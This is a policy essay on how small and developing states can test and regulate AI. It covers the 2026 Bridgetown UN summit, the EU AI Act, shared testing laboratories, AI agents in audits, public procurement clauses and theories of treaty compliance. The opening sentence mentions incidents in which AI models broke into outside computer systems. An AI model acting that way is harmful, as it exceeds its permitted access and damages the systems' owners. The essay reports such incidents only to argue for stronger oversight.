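Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The hosts' closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

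The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot do this alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already argued for common testing methods in Geneva in July. The United Nations recorded him saying that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology".

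Gill describes the framework as something states can use to build their own systems, not as a treaty or regulation. He told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg that countries would make different choices but could share terms, comparable evaluations and information about serious incidents and near misses. Comparable evaluations would help a small state most, because its officials could read test reports from several countries without working out each time what the scores meant.

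The UN already backs a network of centres for AI capacity-building. Guterres told the summit that it has 27 centres in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). By February, governments in 14 countries had nominated institutions, and Trinidad and Tobago was the only small island state among them. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), governments nominate existing universities and institutes, and each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services that other members can request. The centres are also preparing blueprints for countries without a centre.

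The network's best-documented success is in training. A Saudi centre gives women a 26-hour online course that ends in a Microsoft certificate. Its director reported 29,000 registrations, 6,000 graduates from 86 countries and an 89 percent completion rate. Since 6,000 is 21 percent of 29,000, the 89 percent must refer to a smaller group, perhaps those who started the course. Kenya has used the programme for more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The course could help an official understand a test report, but 26 hours is too short to learn to run an audit. The centres could add testing to their offer sheets at little cost, for example by having a Senegalese university lend native speakers to judge a chatbot's answers in Wolof.

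Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of GPUs, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Such a pool would be wasteful if it were used only for testing. An eight-chip machine at Google's top price costs $768,000 a year. If twelve small testing units each used it for 100 hours a year, it would stand idle 86 percent of the time. They could rent the same 1,200 hours for about $105,000. The pool makes more sense if universities and companies use it too, or if the law forbids testers to send health or bank records out of the region. In the second case, members would first have to let those records move between their countries.

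### The European Union as a working case

The European Union, whose smallest members have fewer people than some Caribbean states, has gone furthest in pooling enforcement. Its AI Act divides the work between the centre and the member states. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

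Member states check most other AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or students. Each government has to name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates systems already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Many governments, including Germany's, missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. The German cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026. The bill gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. Germany has Europe's largest economy, so smaller and poorer states elsewhere will probably find it even harder to name and staff an authority.

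The Digital Omnibus amendment moved more supervision to the AI Office in 2026. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some fields, including law enforcement and financial institutions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

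In Malta, which has about 570,000 people, a complaint about a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would therefore go to the AI Office in Brussels, while Maltese officials would handle one about a local bank's credit-scoring system. Maltese officials might also investigate a local employer's hiring tool that one company built on a foreign developer's model. If the investigation stalls because the developer won't explain the model, the Maltese authority can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information it can obtain within 30 days. National authorities can also consult a panel of independent scientists, sometimes for a fee. The supervisor on the hypothetical island has no such office or panel to consult.

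Pooling AI safety funding through the EU is cheap for Malta. If member states split the EU's 2025 allocation of $51 million by population, Malta's share would be about $65,000, roughly the cost of one tester.

The EU's new powers have hardly had time to produce results. When Anthropic denied European regulators access to its Mythos model in the spring, the Commission could not yet enforce these duties, so the refusal is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a formal order. Other regions could copy the EU's division of work more easily than the powers behind it. The EU has a court, a common budget and a market of 450 million people. The Caribbean Community also has a court and a common market, but its market is far smaller, and the African Union cannot pass laws that bind companies directly.

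### What AI agents can do in an audit

AI agents can now do much of the desk work in an audit, which makes a small joint team more useful. An agent can read a vendor's documents, write the code that compares approval rates, vary and translate test questions, run them overnight and draft the report. Open tools already automate some of this work. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one model tests another in invented situations and a third scores the conversation.

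AI agents could make checks much faster. Suppose that half of an eight-week check is reading, coding and drafting, and that an agent cuts the time for that half by four-fifths. The check then takes 4.8 weeks, and a unit that used to examine five systems a year can examine about eight. If the agent uses 100 million tokens at $5 per million, it adds $500 to the cost of each check.

Judging replies in smaller languages needs more care, because AI judges often disagreed with people in the network's joint tests. Newer models are probably better, and a regulator can check by asking native speakers to mark 200 randomly chosen replies and comparing their marks with the AI judge's. This takes about ten hours and costs $200. If the two disagree on 10 percent of the replies, the margin of error is about four points either way. A joint body could repeat the check for each member's language whenever it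 changed the judge, and publish the error rates.

People still have to decide which systems to examine and get access to them. They have to visit the clinic, where they may learn that nurses ignore the tool's alerts, which no agent would find in the vendor's files. They decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable, and an official has to sign the order and defend it in court. Most agents come from the companies whose products regulators examine. A joint laboratory can reduce this conflict of interest by running two agents from different makers, or an open-weight model on its own machines, and having a person investigate any disagreement.

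### Money, control and speed

The money for the largest proposals does not yet exist. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment* records Guterres's call in February for a Global Fund on AI, for which he later sought about $3 billion in first pledges. He said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. Nine months later, the Bridgetown closing statement contained no firm funding commitments and named no donors, as the Berliner Zeitung pointed out.

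Testing might not get much of the money even if the donors came forward. In February Guterres listed the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Reserving one percent for testing would provide $30 million, enough to run 22 four-person units for five years. Foundations are another possible source. A white paper launched at a meeting in New York in September argues that philanthropy should pay for independent evaluation and shared infrastructure, which companies and governments often neglect. According to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, the meeting ended with one agreement, between two Emirati foundations, to explore ways of helping communities use AI.

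The lack of donors is a serious objection to the fund and the GPU pools, but a weak one to a regional laboratory, which twelve states could start with $600,000 of their own money.

A donor could also take control. If a rich government gave the Caribbean laboratory $1.4 million a year on top of the members' $600,000, it would be paying 70 percent of the budget. Even without a formal vote, it could discourage the laboratory from testing models made by the donor country's companies by hinting that it might leave. The members could protect themselves by using their fees for salaries and the donor's money only for computing and extra tests. If the donor withdrew, the laboratory would do less but keep its staff.

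A strong member can also shape joint work without paying for all of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute in the international network, hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent standards agency, says that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. CAISI may have had the best methods, but a member with no institute had little chance to propose others. Companies have a similar role in Singapore's foundation, where leading members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, help set the direction. The free software is still useful, because outsiders can read the code and change the tests.

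In September, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards" that they had little part in shaping, according to the Straits Times article *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. A seat in every forum would not solve this, because small states lack the people to fill the seats. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper from the intergovernmental South Centre, argues that overlapping forums have often pushed developing countries' priorities aside. Gill expects a second UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, a Swiss summit that June and a G20 summit in Manchester that December. A regulator with three specialists cannot follow all of these and also test anything, but twelve governments could share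 one regional delegate who follows them on their instructions.

Joint bodies also tend to decide slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first of the postponed duties for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. AI models change much faster, so a laboratory that needed twelve ministers to approve each new test would always be testing outdated models.

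The members could vote once a year on the budget and priorities and let the director start any test below a fixed cost. They could also agree that the laboratory may publish its results without their approval, so that no government could hold back an embarrassing report about a system it had bought. Each state would still make the slower decisions itself, such as whether to ban a product.

### The United States and China

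The American government accepts technical cooperation but opposes central authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at centralised control of AI. He argued that good use of the technology depends on free citizens and sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel, while 117 voted in favour.

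President Donald Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and told the General Assembly in September that people vastly exaggerate them. That month he also brought together technology companies, which accepted a voluntary safety code, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The United States remains in the international network, sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and offers partner countries packages of American chips, models and software. A small state that accepts such a package may still need independent testers, because the seller has a stake in the test results.

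China argues for a system centred on the UN, in which all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 its government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to help the Global South build capacity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a World Internet Conference report by experts who do not speak for the government, makes the argument more fully. It argues that export controls and "technological blockades" weaken other countries' ability and willingness to take part in governing AI. Delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 similarly warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

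China's position offers small states more of what they ask for, namely equal access and a UN forum. But a cooperation organisation that China proposed and largely paid for would have the same problem with its main funder as one funded mainly by the United States. A prospective member should ask whether it could test Chinese models with their safeguards off and publish what it found.

The United States and China have each joined the pool that suits them. Of the two, only the United States belongs to the international network, and only China had nominated a centre to the UN's network by February. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either had committed to the Bridgetown appeal. It also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan note that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. Gill helped organise the summit, so he has an interest in presenting it as the place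 where that might change.

A laboratory shared by twelve small island states could examine a credit-scoring system, a hospital tool or an open-weight model without permission from Washington or Beijing. Its access to the strongest closed models would depend on the developer and its home government, and it could lose that access, as India lost its access to Mythos.

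## The case for fitting rules to existing institutions

A state can also narrow the capacity gap by setting only the AI standards that its courts, bank supervisors, health regulators and purchasing offices can already check, and adding more once it has people to apply them. Supporters of this approach argue that a law doesn't protect people if nobody can apply it. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, argue that such a law also does harm, because citizens believe they have protection, investors expect a working regulator, and the government looks ready for AI while its databases cannot exchange data.

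### Bangladesh's seven regulators

In a national AI policy released early in 2026, Bangladesh's government proposed seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a national language model, and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Average income in Bangladesh is about $2,800 a year, and 38 percent of rural people use the internet. Chowdhury and Das, who both worked in the country's civil service, expect one of the new bodies, a data governance authority, to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, most with no background in machine learning.

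Dividing scarce staff among seven offices also makes each office fragile. Suppose each had the minimum unit of four testers described earlier, with a 6 percent chance that all four leave within three years. The chance that at least one of the seven offices loses everybody is then

1 − 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three. If the same 28 people worked in one office, the chance of losing them all would be practically zero.

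Chowdhury and Das write from experience, and the policy has no results to study yet. The government could still merge the proposed bodies or open them one at a time, though similar plans elsewhere have moved slowly. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026, and the promised Responsible AI Office still did not exist that April. Rwanda's equivalent office had not opened three years after the government approved its policy. Rwanda expected the policy to cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million by the end of the first. Indonesia has not created the ethics council that its 2020 strategy called for.

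Outside help may explain part of the mismatch. Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda all worked with the German development agency GIZ and with UNESCO, whose advisers know AI ethics well but do not have to staff the offices afterwards. Google put $2.1 million into developing Nigeria's 2025 strategy, which drew on a Google report that recommended moving to cloud services first.

Chowdhury and Das want these governments to act now, starting with government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before their offices use AI, and rules for two or three sectors instead of the whole economy.

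### Mauritius and the Cayman Islands

Mauritius, a country of 1.26 million people, published its FAIR guidelines for AI in April 2026. Their four principles are fairness, accountability, inclusiveness, and integrity and responsibility. According to the African technology news site TechCabal, the guidelines apply to any AI system that affects people in Mauritius, wherever its maker is based. Systems in high-risk sectors such as financial technology and gaming should undergo bias audits, foreign providers should name a representative in the country, and an identifiable person must be accountable for each system's decisions.

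Mauritius cannot yet fine companies for ignoring its guidelines. The government expects the guidelines to influence its purchasing standards and sector rules, and eventually to form the basis of legislation. Starting without penalties lets officials find out which requirements they can check before they make any binding. South Africa's government instead proposed penalties from the start, in a draft policy that included fines of about $530,000 and prison terms of up to ten years. It withdrew the draft in the month Mauritius published its guidelines.

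A foreign vendor can ignore Mauritius's voluntary guidelines without losing anything until a buyer or regulator insists on them. Financial technology and gaming are sensible places to start because governments commonly license both industries and can make a bias audit a condition of the licence. TechCabal still expects questions about enforcement capacity once the guidelines become binding.

The Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, plans to regulate AI without creating a new regulator. *When the framework doesn't fit*, by Deasey-Weinstein of the government's digital strategy team, describes the plan. The financial regulator already supervises firms according to their risk, and the Ombudsman already handles compliance across borders, so the government would train these two offices to deal with AI. Deasey-Weinstein points out that in a place this small, everyone who has to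 approve a change can meet in one room and run a trial within months. But the plan builds on a regulator that already oversees a large finance industry, and a poorer island of the same size might have nothing comparable.

### Laws that already apply

Before drafting an AI law, a government can ask each regulator which of its existing powers cover AI. Britain did this in 2023, when it asked its regulators to apply five common principles within their own fields. Most countries already have some relevant law. Of 121 economies in a World Bank database, almost all have a data protection law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when a computer has made a decision about them.

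Data protection offices can often act without testing an AI system. In 2023 a company in Senegal applied to use facial recognition to monitor its employees, and the data protection commission refused because of the risk to their privacy. The commission then limited the use of biometric data in workplaces generally. It did not need to measure the system's accuracy, because a perfectly accurate system would have been just as intrusive.

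Consumer law works in a similar way when it forbids misleading advertising. If a company sells a medical chatbot as "94 percent accurate", the consumer office can require it to prove the claim for the version on sale and in the languages its customers speak. If the proof is weak, the office may be able to order the advertisement withdrawn.

Duties on deployers let officials examine decisions instead of algorithms. The World Bank describes a government AI system that denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of wrongful exclusions. If the law had required the welfare office to show her the record behind the refusal and let a clerk correct it, she would have seen the mistake, and the clerk could have fixed it without knowing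 anything about machine learning. In 2024 Mexico imposed duties of this kind on digital platform companies, which must tell workers when algorithms make decisions about them and give them access to human review.

A local representative is a person or company in the country that can receive a regulator's orders on behalf of a foreign provider. A regulator cannot easily force a distant company to appoint one, but it can forbid banks and hospitals to buy from companies without one. The duty then falls on local buyers, who could lose their licences if they break the rule.

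Liability requires the least administration, because it takes effect when a victim sues. A patient harmed by a clinic's diagnostic tool would sue the clinic, which would try to recover the money from the vendor. Courts can hear such cases without an AI inspectorate, but only after the harm, and they need logs to show what the system did. Chowdhury and Das also warn that the people most exposed to AI errors, such as rural women and informal workers, are the least likely to use their legal rights. The American states of Colorado and Texas soften liability by letting deployers defend themselves if they can show that they followed a federal risk management framework. A small state that copied this defence would have to decide whether good paperwork should excuse a deployer whose system fails on the local population.

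### Where officials really make the decisions

In July 2026 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *Small States, Big Signals*, a study of how governments with limited resources deal with AI in practice. UNDP staff held workshops, met stakeholders and worked with officials in eleven countries and territories through a programme on AI trust and safety. The study does not rank the countries or recommend a single regulatory model.

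UNDP's main finding is that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI outside policy frameworks, when they choose a product, sign a vendor's contract or accept a software update. Civil servants also decide informally to use AI tools, often with no guidance, approval process or person clearly responsible for the result. UNDP therefore recommends building checks into these ordinary tasks instead of adding a separate layer of AI rules.

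The method is better suited to finding such patterns than to measuring them. The finding does not show what share of decisions officials make this way, and the governments involved had joined a UNDP programme, so they may be more interested in AI safety than most. A companion study, UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), drew on 26 national assessments and also describes AI entering governments through purchases and vendors' platforms. However, UNDP carried out those assessments too, at governments' request.

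Research on aid organisations provides more independent support. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026), by the digital rights group Access Now, found that AI often entered these organisations through updates and add-ons to products they already used, without anyone formally deciding to adopt it. A purchasing office that checks a product once, mostly on price, would miss these changes. A law that requires an assessment only when a company first puts a system on the market would not cover them either.

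UNDP reported in September that programme participants in Trinidad and Tobago saw purchasing as a way to control AI before any AI law exists. A ministry can put its expectations into its next contract without asking parliament for new powers. But oversight of AI in the country is spread across several institutions, and someone still has to make sure they all ask vendors for the same things.

### Contract terms for a public buyer

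Governments buy enough to make this route worthwhile. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries at 13 percent of national income, about $5.4 trillion a year. AI is still a small share of this spending. The World Bank advises governments to make sure every AI contract gives them data they can take with them, connections that work with other suppliers' products, and the right to invite new bids.

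In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister in the Maldives, proposes terms that would suit very small governments. He asks for tamper-evident logs, a human reviewer with power to overturn decisions, advance notice of model changes, and a list of the vendor's data sources and subcontractors. He also wants a copy of the model held in escrow by a third party, which would release it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy.

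Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further at the Bridgetown summit, saying that her government needs an emergency switch for AI and that the right to stop using a system at any time must be a condition of buying it, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

Suppose the health ministry on the hypothetical island of 300,000 people buys a medical chatbot for $120,000 a year. It could ask for the following terms.

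| Term | What the contract would require | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The vendor supplies its results for the exact version on sale, and the chatbot passes the ministry's 300 local questions before the first payment | Local nurses and one ministry official |
| Audit rights | The ministry, or a tester it chooses, may question the system and read its logs at any time | The national audit office for records, a consultant or university for the system |
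| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, its standing instructions or its subcontractors | The same nurses, by repeating the 300 questions |
| Incident notice | The vendor reports dangerous answers, data leaks and break-ins within 72 hours | The data protection office and the computer incident team, by comparing reports with clinics' complaints |
| Human review | A patient can ask a nurse to review any advice | The Ombudsman |
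| Exit | The vendor returns the ministry's records and settings in a format that another supplier can use | The ministry's computer staff, by a trial export once a year |
| Shut-off | The ministry may stop using the chatbot at any time, without penalty | Clinic managers, by running without it for one day a year |

These terms differ in how much they depend on the vendor's honesty. The nurses can find out for themselves whether the chatbot answers their questions well. Incident notice is weaker because the vendor learns of most incidents first and may be the only one who ever does. The ministry can discourage the vendor from hiding incidents by adding a clause that ends the contract if one goes unreported.

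The ministry also needs a penalty it can impose without going to court. If it holds back a tenth of each payment until the end of the year, it will have $12,000, more than the $7,000 cost of the local test. If the chatbot fails the test after an update, the ministry keeps the money. The World Bank recommends going further and tying payment to results.

A shut-off right is of little use if the clinics cannot manage without the system. If patients ask the chatbot 50,000 questions a year and a nurse would need five minutes to answer each one, replacing it would take about 4,200 hours of work a year, or 350 hours a month. At $20 an hour, a month without the chatbot would cost about $7,000 and occupy two nurses full time. The ministry could afford that if it had not dismissed the nurses when it bought the chatbot. A shut-off right for a national identity system on which every bank and clinic depends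 might be unusable from the day the system starts.

The World Bank warns that low-cost pilots, vendor partnerships and donor-funded packages bypass ordinary purchasing, while records and settings build up in the vendor's system. By the time officials negotiate a contract, they have often chosen the vendor in practice. A ministry should therefore ask for exit and shut-off terms before the pilot begins, while the vendor is still trying to win the contract.

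### States that host deployers

In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer give a more general reason to think that small states can enforce AI rules. They distinguish a few developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use other companies' models. Almost every country is a deployer state.

They argue that a country's authorities can punish a deployer without another government's help, because it has an office and assets there. Deployers are also numerous. Hacker and colleagues do not expect a few giants to dominate the market for AI applications, because adapting a model costs far less than building one. When there are many firms, they find it harder to lobby together for lenient enforcement, and those that obey the rules have a reason to report or sue competitors that do not, which gives the state some enforcement at no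 cost. Regulators also face less competition for staff, since small firms cannot match the salaries at the largest developers.

Deployers may even want stricter rules for developers, because they would get safer products and could share liability with the developers. The distinction between the two groups is also changing. A local company that further trains an open-weight model on local data makes some of the same choices as a developer, and the local regulator can ask it about them.

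The argument depends on competition, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge when they say that governments should first prevent a few firms from dominating the deployer market. That advice is hard to follow on an island with three commercial banks. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) lists narrow vendor markets among the normal conditions of such states. If all three banks rent the same credit-scoring system, none gains by reporting the others, and the other two will probably also refuse customers whom one bank refuses unfairly.

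The government is often the most important deployer, and its regulator may hesitate to punish a ministry. Other deployers may be easy for a regulator to reach but unable to answer its questions. The island's lender, for example, could hand over its own records but not the vendor's formula. So the deployer-state argument is strongest for duties a deployer can meet alone, such as giving reasons, keeping logs and offering human review, and in countries with enough banks or clinics for customers to choose between. Hacker and colleagues themselves expect developers of general-purpose models to remain hard to regulate, and suggest that deployer states cooperate through international standards bodies to influence those developers.

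### Adopting first and regulating lightly

Some advocates of modest rules worry more about using too little AI than about checking too little of it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing countries to act "with care but without delay" and to "adopt and adapt, then advance", which means using existing tools, fitting them to local conditions, and building frontier models later. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training enough doctors would take generations. On this view, people also die, without anyone filing a complaint, when a rule keeps a useful diagnostic tool out of a clinic with no doctor.

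The World Bank would start with voluntary industry standards for impact assessments, independent audits and testing. Technical experts write these standards and can revise them faster than parliaments revise laws. They have published or begun more than 800 for AI. Governments would use existing laws where companies fail to protect people, and write new rules only for the harms that remain. Deasey-Weinstein similarly reports that many small countries teach people about AI before they regulate it.

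The World Bank wants safeguards in place from the outset rather than leaving them to the market. It warns that companies may write standards and then ignore them, that harm can spread faster than benefits, and that one large failure could put a population off AI for years. It cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 percent wanted more regulation. In the Bank's own survey of senior officials in low- and lower-middle-income economies, about 43 percent named the absence of policies, frameworks and standards as a main obstacle to their governments' use of AI, which suggests that a complete lack of rules can also slow adoption.

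The case for speed also depends on the tools working, and there is little evidence on whether they do in poorer countries. Of 9,762 studies of digital health tools based on AI, only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in low-resource settings, and only 17 gave causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. One tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from high-income countries. Adopting first makes sense for a drafting assistant that an official can correct. For a diagnostic tool in a clinic with no doctor, where nobody there can recognise a wrong answer, a small local trial before purchase would delay the benefits only slightly.

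### Vendors who refuse and citizens without contracts

One objection to relying on contracts is that a vendor can refuse the terms. Shareef writes that a small state buying a national identity system may find two credible vendors instead of twenty, and that its contract is negligible to a global supplier. Officials would like a system that serves every citizen, creates no surveillance power, uses algorithms they can fully audit and costs less than half a million dollars. He says that no vendor can supply this, and that officials know it before they write the tender.

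The ministry can still secure some of the protections if the vendor refuses. It can ask its 300 questions with an ordinary subscription, keep enough nurses to run without the chatbot, sign for one year instead of five, and store its own copy of every conversation. It cannot get training data, advance notice or access to the vendor's logs this way. Several governments could also buy together, as they do for vaccines through the alliance Gavi, and the World Bank suggests joint commitments to buy only AI tools that meet common terms. Twelve islands with $120,000 each would offer $1.44 million a year. A regional software company would probably compete hard for that, but a frontier developer might still consider it too small to matter.

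Demanding procurement terms can hurt local firms. Research ICT Africa's *Procurement as a justice failure* describes how buyers favour size, past contracts and heavy compliance paperwork, which shuts out small African companies and strengthens global vendors. Buyers can reduce this effect by testing performance instead of requiring documents. A start-up can pass a test of 300 local questions as easily as a multinational can, and may do better in the local language, but it may not be able to afford an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

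Public buyers do not reliably use the powers they have, either. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, discusses a United Nations working group's finding that states largely buy and deploy AI without adequate safeguards, and concludes that legislatures need to act far more decisively. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a non-profit that works on public purchasing, says that governments need their own experts to evaluate tools and manage vendors. It cites a finding that building AI capacity was American states' weakest area. A purchasing officer on a small island will not do better without help. Model clauses and one trained colleague would be a start and cost much less than a new regulator.

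None of this covers a chatbot that citizens use on their own phones. In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026). If the island has 200,000 working-age people and matches that rate, about 31,000 of them use such tools. Most accepted the terms with one tap, and their government had no part in writing them. Civil servants who paste case files into a private account are in the same position, although their employer can forbid it.

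Existing law gives the state a few options for regulating chatbots. The Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 under a 2012 cybercrime law. A telephone company that bundles a chatbot with its data plans is a licensed deployer, so the telecommunications regulator can set conditions for it. When a resident downloads the app directly from the developer, no local bank, clinic or telephone company is involved, and the regulator has to deal with the developer itself.

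## Whether the obstacle is expertise or bargaining power

A regulator dealing directly with a foreign developer can fail because its staff cannot show that the developer broke a rule, or because the developer ignores the finding, knowing that the country can do little to hurt it. Training solves the first problem but does little about the second, so anyone who pays for training needs to know which is more common.

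A rough calculation shows how expertise and bargaining power interact. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by breaking a rule, and that training raises a regulator's chance of proving the breach from 5 percent to 50 percent. In a small country, the firm would leave before it lost more than $1 million, so the expected penalty rises from $50,000 to $500,000 and the firm still has no reason to comply. In a country that can impose a loss of $100 million, the same training raises the expected penalty from $5 million, which would not deter the firm, to $50 million, which would. Some firms obey for the sake of their reputation or as a matter of course, so the calculation applies only to firms that weigh the expected penalty against the savings.

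### Why states break agreements

Scholars of international relations had a similar debate in the 1990s about why states break treaties. In the article *On Compliance* (1993), which led to their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes argued that states seldom break them on purpose. More often, they wrote, the text is unclear, the state lacks the means to carry it out, or the required changes take longer than the treaty allows.

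Lack of means matters most when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. A state that signs a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them on the power stations and drivers that produce the gas. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their use of the chemicals it covers. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. The parties had also agreed to help developing countries pay the extra costs of compliance, which no earlier treaty had provided for on a significant scale.

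Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply but gave a different reason. They compared states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance does not show that they would obey a demanding treaty without the threat of punishment.

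They illustrated this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Either country can gain for a while by cheating, and the other can respond by abandoning the agreement for a number of periods. With the values they chose, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but no length of punishment can protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In this model, a penalty works only if the cheating country loses at least as much from it as it gains by cheating.

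From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged several times that amount. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and nearly all owners installed the tanks. This case supports both explanations to some extent, since the new rule was easier to check and more expensive to break.

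If Chayes and Chayes are right about AI, small states need trained staff, clearer rules and time. If Downs and colleagues are right, these measures will be enough for standards that place little burden on a developer, such as publishing a summary of its tests, but not for standards that place a heavy burden on it, such as delaying a release or letting outsiders test a model with its safeguards off. The second view explains a small state's problem but offers little remedy. Few other countries could have done what the United States did between 1974 and 1994, when, as Downs and colleagues note, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the trade disputes it took to the world trade body of the time.

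The comparison with treaties is imperfect because a state chooses which treaties to sign, while a company has to obey the law wherever it does business. But a company can leave a country, so a small state that asks for too much may lose the service.

### What a developer can withhold

In 2026 developers largely decided which governments could test their strongest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers are among the best that any government employs, so expertise does not guarantee access. Expertise probably helps, because developers learn from good testers, while a regulator with three officials has little to offer them in return.

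The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A small regulator may not get even an ordinary subscriber's access to those models. Developers also choose most of the test data that government experts see, and a trained official can notice that data is missing but cannot make the developer provide it.

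American law limits what evidence a company can provide, even when the company is willing. Dias says the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts companies from giving users' communications to foreign authorities, has already caused difficulties in many countries in court cases involving digital evidence. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the foreign government asks the American government to obtain the records, which often takes months. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a government that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do, can send its order straight to the company. Both routes mainly serve criminal investigations, so they are of little use to an office that checks whether a chatbot meets a safety standard.

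This barrier matters less for AI than it might seem, because the Act protects what users write and does not obviously cover a developer's own test results, list of data sources or instructions to a model. A developer that wants to keep those private will more likely call them trade secrets. A regulator looking into a dangerous answer can also ask the resident who received it for a copy of the conversation.

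### Trade reprisals and leaving the market

Tariff threats like those over the EU's AI Act can also deter a small state from enforcing its rules. In 2025 the United States applied similar pressure over other kinds of digital regulation. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. When Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods that July, his main complaint was the prosecution of a former president, but he also objected to Brazilian court orders against American social media companies.

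Lesotho, a country of about 2.3 million people, shows how the pressure can work on a small state without an explicit demand. The United States announced a 50 percent tariff on its goods in April 2025. Later that month Lesotho licensed Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to a leaked American diplomatic memo, Lesotho's government hoped the licence would show goodwill in trade talks, though it may have wanted the service anyway. None of these disputes was about an AI standard, but a trade ministry that remembers them may ask the AI regulator to go easy on an American developer.

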